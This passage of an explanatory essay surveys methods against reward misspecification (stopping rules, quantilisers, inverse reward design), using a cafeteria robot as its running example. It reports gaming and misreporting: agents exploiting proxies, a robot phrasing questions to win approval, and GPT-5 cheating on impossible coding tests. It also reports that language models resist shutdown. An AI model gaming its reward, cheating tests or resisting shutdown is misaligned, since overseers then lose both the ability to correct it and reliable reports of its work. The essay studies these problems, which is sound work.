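Their method comes from a geometric account of why the decline happens. They treat each *policy*, a complete way of behaving, as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible policies fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of it the further it lies in that direction.

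The proxy and the true reward are therefore two directions with an angle between them. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid and heads straight along the proxy gains true reward as well. When it hits a face, it slides along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, and this may lower the true reward. Each new face changes the agent's direction again, and the true reward may start falling at any of these turns.

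At the first sitting, the kitchen had spare capacity, so the robot could increase servings without making anyone worse off. The budget was one of the limits on how far this could go. Once the robot reached it, it could add servings only by cutting something else.

Now suppose the manager is confident that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues show that the agent should stop when

proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × the same rate at the start

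If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is one half, so the agent stops once a change in behaviour earns less than half of what an equally large change earned at the start. By then its path has turned more than 60 degrees from the proxy. The true reward could lie another 30 degrees beyond the proxy, and the next step would then reduce it. With a bound of 10 degrees, the agent can continue until its gains fall to 17 per cent of the original rate, while with 60 degrees it must stop when they fall below 87 per cent.

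Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and a path along a cliff edge. They generated true rewards at random and paired them with proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

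The rule is expensive because it is pessimistic. It stops the agent as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential. (The 19.3 per cent describes randomly generated rewards, so it doesn't tell us how often the rewards that engineers write would fail.)

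The manager's main difficulty would be finding θ. The angle is zero only if the two rewards rank every policy in the same order, so it depends on ways of running the kitchen that she has never seen. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, or from how much data a learned reward is based on. She only loses some performance if her bound on θ is too large, but if it is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

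Neth proposes a weaker rule that doesn't require knowing the angle. People build the best proxy they can, let the machine pursue it, and stop when things start getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They don't have to measure true utility, but they must be able to tell whether it is going up or down. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, and also for AI if the machine doesn't resist being switched off. He cites some evidence that current language models do resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

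It can be hard to tell even whether nourishment is improving or declining. Nourishment changes over months, and a robot that changes the menu every day would have tried about 90 menus before a three-monthly health check. If the check showed a decline, the manager would still have to work out whether the robot or a bad winter for flu had caused it. Neth raises both problems, delay and attribution. His rule also doesn't guarantee an improvement, because things may get worse from the first day.

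### Choosing from what the cooks would do

Taylor's own proposal, published in 2016, changes how the machine chooses. A *quantiliser* starts from a set of plans that people trust, such as those human cooks would come up with, weighted by how likely a cook is to choose each one. It ranks them by the count and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

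This limits the harm it can do. Discarding the bottom nine-tenths of the plans makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before, and the discarded ones impossible. So for every plan,

chance that the quantiliser picks it ≤ (1/*q*) × chance that a cook picks it

Multiplying both sides by the harm the plan does, and adding up over all the plans, gives

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the cooks

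At *q* = 0.1, the robot does at most ten times as much harm on average as the cooks would, and at *q* = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much, however wrong the count is. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may always choose a plan that only one cook in a million would consider.

An invented example with 1,000 equally likely plans for a sitting shows what we give up for safety. In 990 of them, the cooks work as usual and feed between 180 and 220 people. In nine, they open a second serving counter and feed 250. In the last one, a cook with a grudge sets the recorded number of servings to a million and feeds nobody.

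| How the robot chooses | Chance of the altered counter | People fed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies a cook at random (*q* = 1) | 0.1% | 200 |
| Picks from the top tenth (*q* = 0.1) | 1% | 219 |
| Picks from the top hundredth (*q* = 0.01) | 10% | 225 |
| Takes the highest count | 100% | 0 |

The best plan would feed 250 people, but no setting of *q* gets close to that on average, because the limit on how often the robot can choose a rare plan applies to brilliant plans as well as terrible ones. The robot will never choose a plan that no cook would think of. The right *q* depends on how bad the worst plans are. If the altered counter did further damage worth more than about 70 lunches, picking from the top tenth of plans would be better than picking from the top hundredth. If it did damage worth more than about 2,000 lunches, the robot should just copy the cooks.

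A quantiliser also answers the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If cooks would almost never hand the kitchen over to a maximiser, the quantiliser will seldom do so either. But MIRI notes that the approach depends entirely on the trusted set, and that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, if the robot chooses separately at each step with *q* = 0.1, two choices can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as it was with the cooks, and six can make a particular sequence a million times as likely.

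The bound also assumes that the things the count leaves out can only do harm. Suppose half the cooks work slowly but notice which diners aren't eating, which does 10 units of good, while the other half rush and upset people, which does 10 units of harm. Only their speed affects the count. The average harm is zero, so the bound, which is a multiple of that average, is also zero. Yet a robot that picks from the top half by count gets only the cooks who rush, and does 10 units of harm every time.

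In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that when these unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the trusted set has a guarantee. He also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, with recordings of human play as the trusted set. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so a maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In another, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, a maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there for points.

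The quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three tasks, but beating a maximiser that fails shows little. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better only at hopping, with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task in which the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey points out that a real quantiliser has only a sample of what people do and copies it imperfectly, so it can fall short of the guarantee. On this evidence, someone with good recordings of cooks at work might do nearly as well by copying all of them as by using a quantiliser.

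*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea to a counter that gives false readings in some situations. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. When 1 state in 100 is corrupt, the best threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a small fraction of states are corrupt, the agent does almost as well on average as it could have done.

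A maximiser would choose a state with a false reading if that reading was the highest. The random choice protects the agent only when accurate high readings greatly outnumber false ones, and they might not in the cafeteria, where honest work stops adding to the count after 250 servings. Visiting every state before choosing is also dangerous if one of those states is a kitchen fire.

### Treating the count as evidence

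Russell remarked that a request is evidence of what people want, but not conclusive evidence. A robot could treat the count the same way and infer which goals would have led a manager to choose it, given the kitchens she had in mind at the time, rather than take the count itself as its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called one version of this approach *inverse reward design* in 2017.

She was thinking of cooks who serve about 200 full trays. There, serving more trays means feeding more people, so she would have given the same instruction whether she wanted more trays served or more people fed. Her instruction is therefore good evidence of what she wants at an ordinary lunch, but almost no evidence of what she would want if the trays were empty.

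The robot still has to choose an action while unsure what she wants. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants people fed and a 10 per cent chance that she wants a high count for its own sake. Lunch for 250 people is worth 250 either way. Serving 2,000 empty trays is worth 2,000 if she wants the count and nothing if she doesn't, an average of 200, so the robot serves lunch. But setting the counter to a million and serving nothing averages 100,000, because an unlikely goal can dominate the average if its scores are large enough.

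A more cautious robot judges each plan by its worst score under any plausible goal. Lunch then scores 250, while the empty trays and the altered counter both score 0. Karwowski and colleagues derive a similar training method, which maximises the worst case over every possible true reward within the angle θ.

The robot can also ask the manager when the two goals disagree. Both favour the second counter, so the robot goes ahead with it, but they disagree about empty trays, so it asks whether a tray without food counts, and she says no. This is better than telling the robot to be less ingenious, which would have discouraged the second counter too. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could similarly show when an agent needs more information about the true reward.

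The method works only if the robot considers the right goals. If it compares only the count and the number of people fed, rice and gravy does well on both, so it never asks about vitamins. Neth doubts that learning people's preferences is any easier than building a good proxy. That seems right if the robot must learn them completely. But to ask a useful question, it needs only two plausible goals that rate a plan differently, and the manager can say which is right.

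The robot must also treat her answers as evidence of what she wants. If it earns a point whenever she says yes, it has a new count to maximise, and it may learn to ask "May I speed up the service?" when it plans to halve the portions. A robot that asked her about every detail of every tray would leave her no time to run the cafeteria, so it also needs some way to tell which disagreements matter.

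Letting language models flag a problem with a task also helps some of them, as it did in Zhong and colleagues' impossible coding tasks. It gives an honest agent something to do when it cannot succeed, whereas an instruction to behave well does not. But GPT-5 sometimes cheated even when it could have reported that the tests were wrong.
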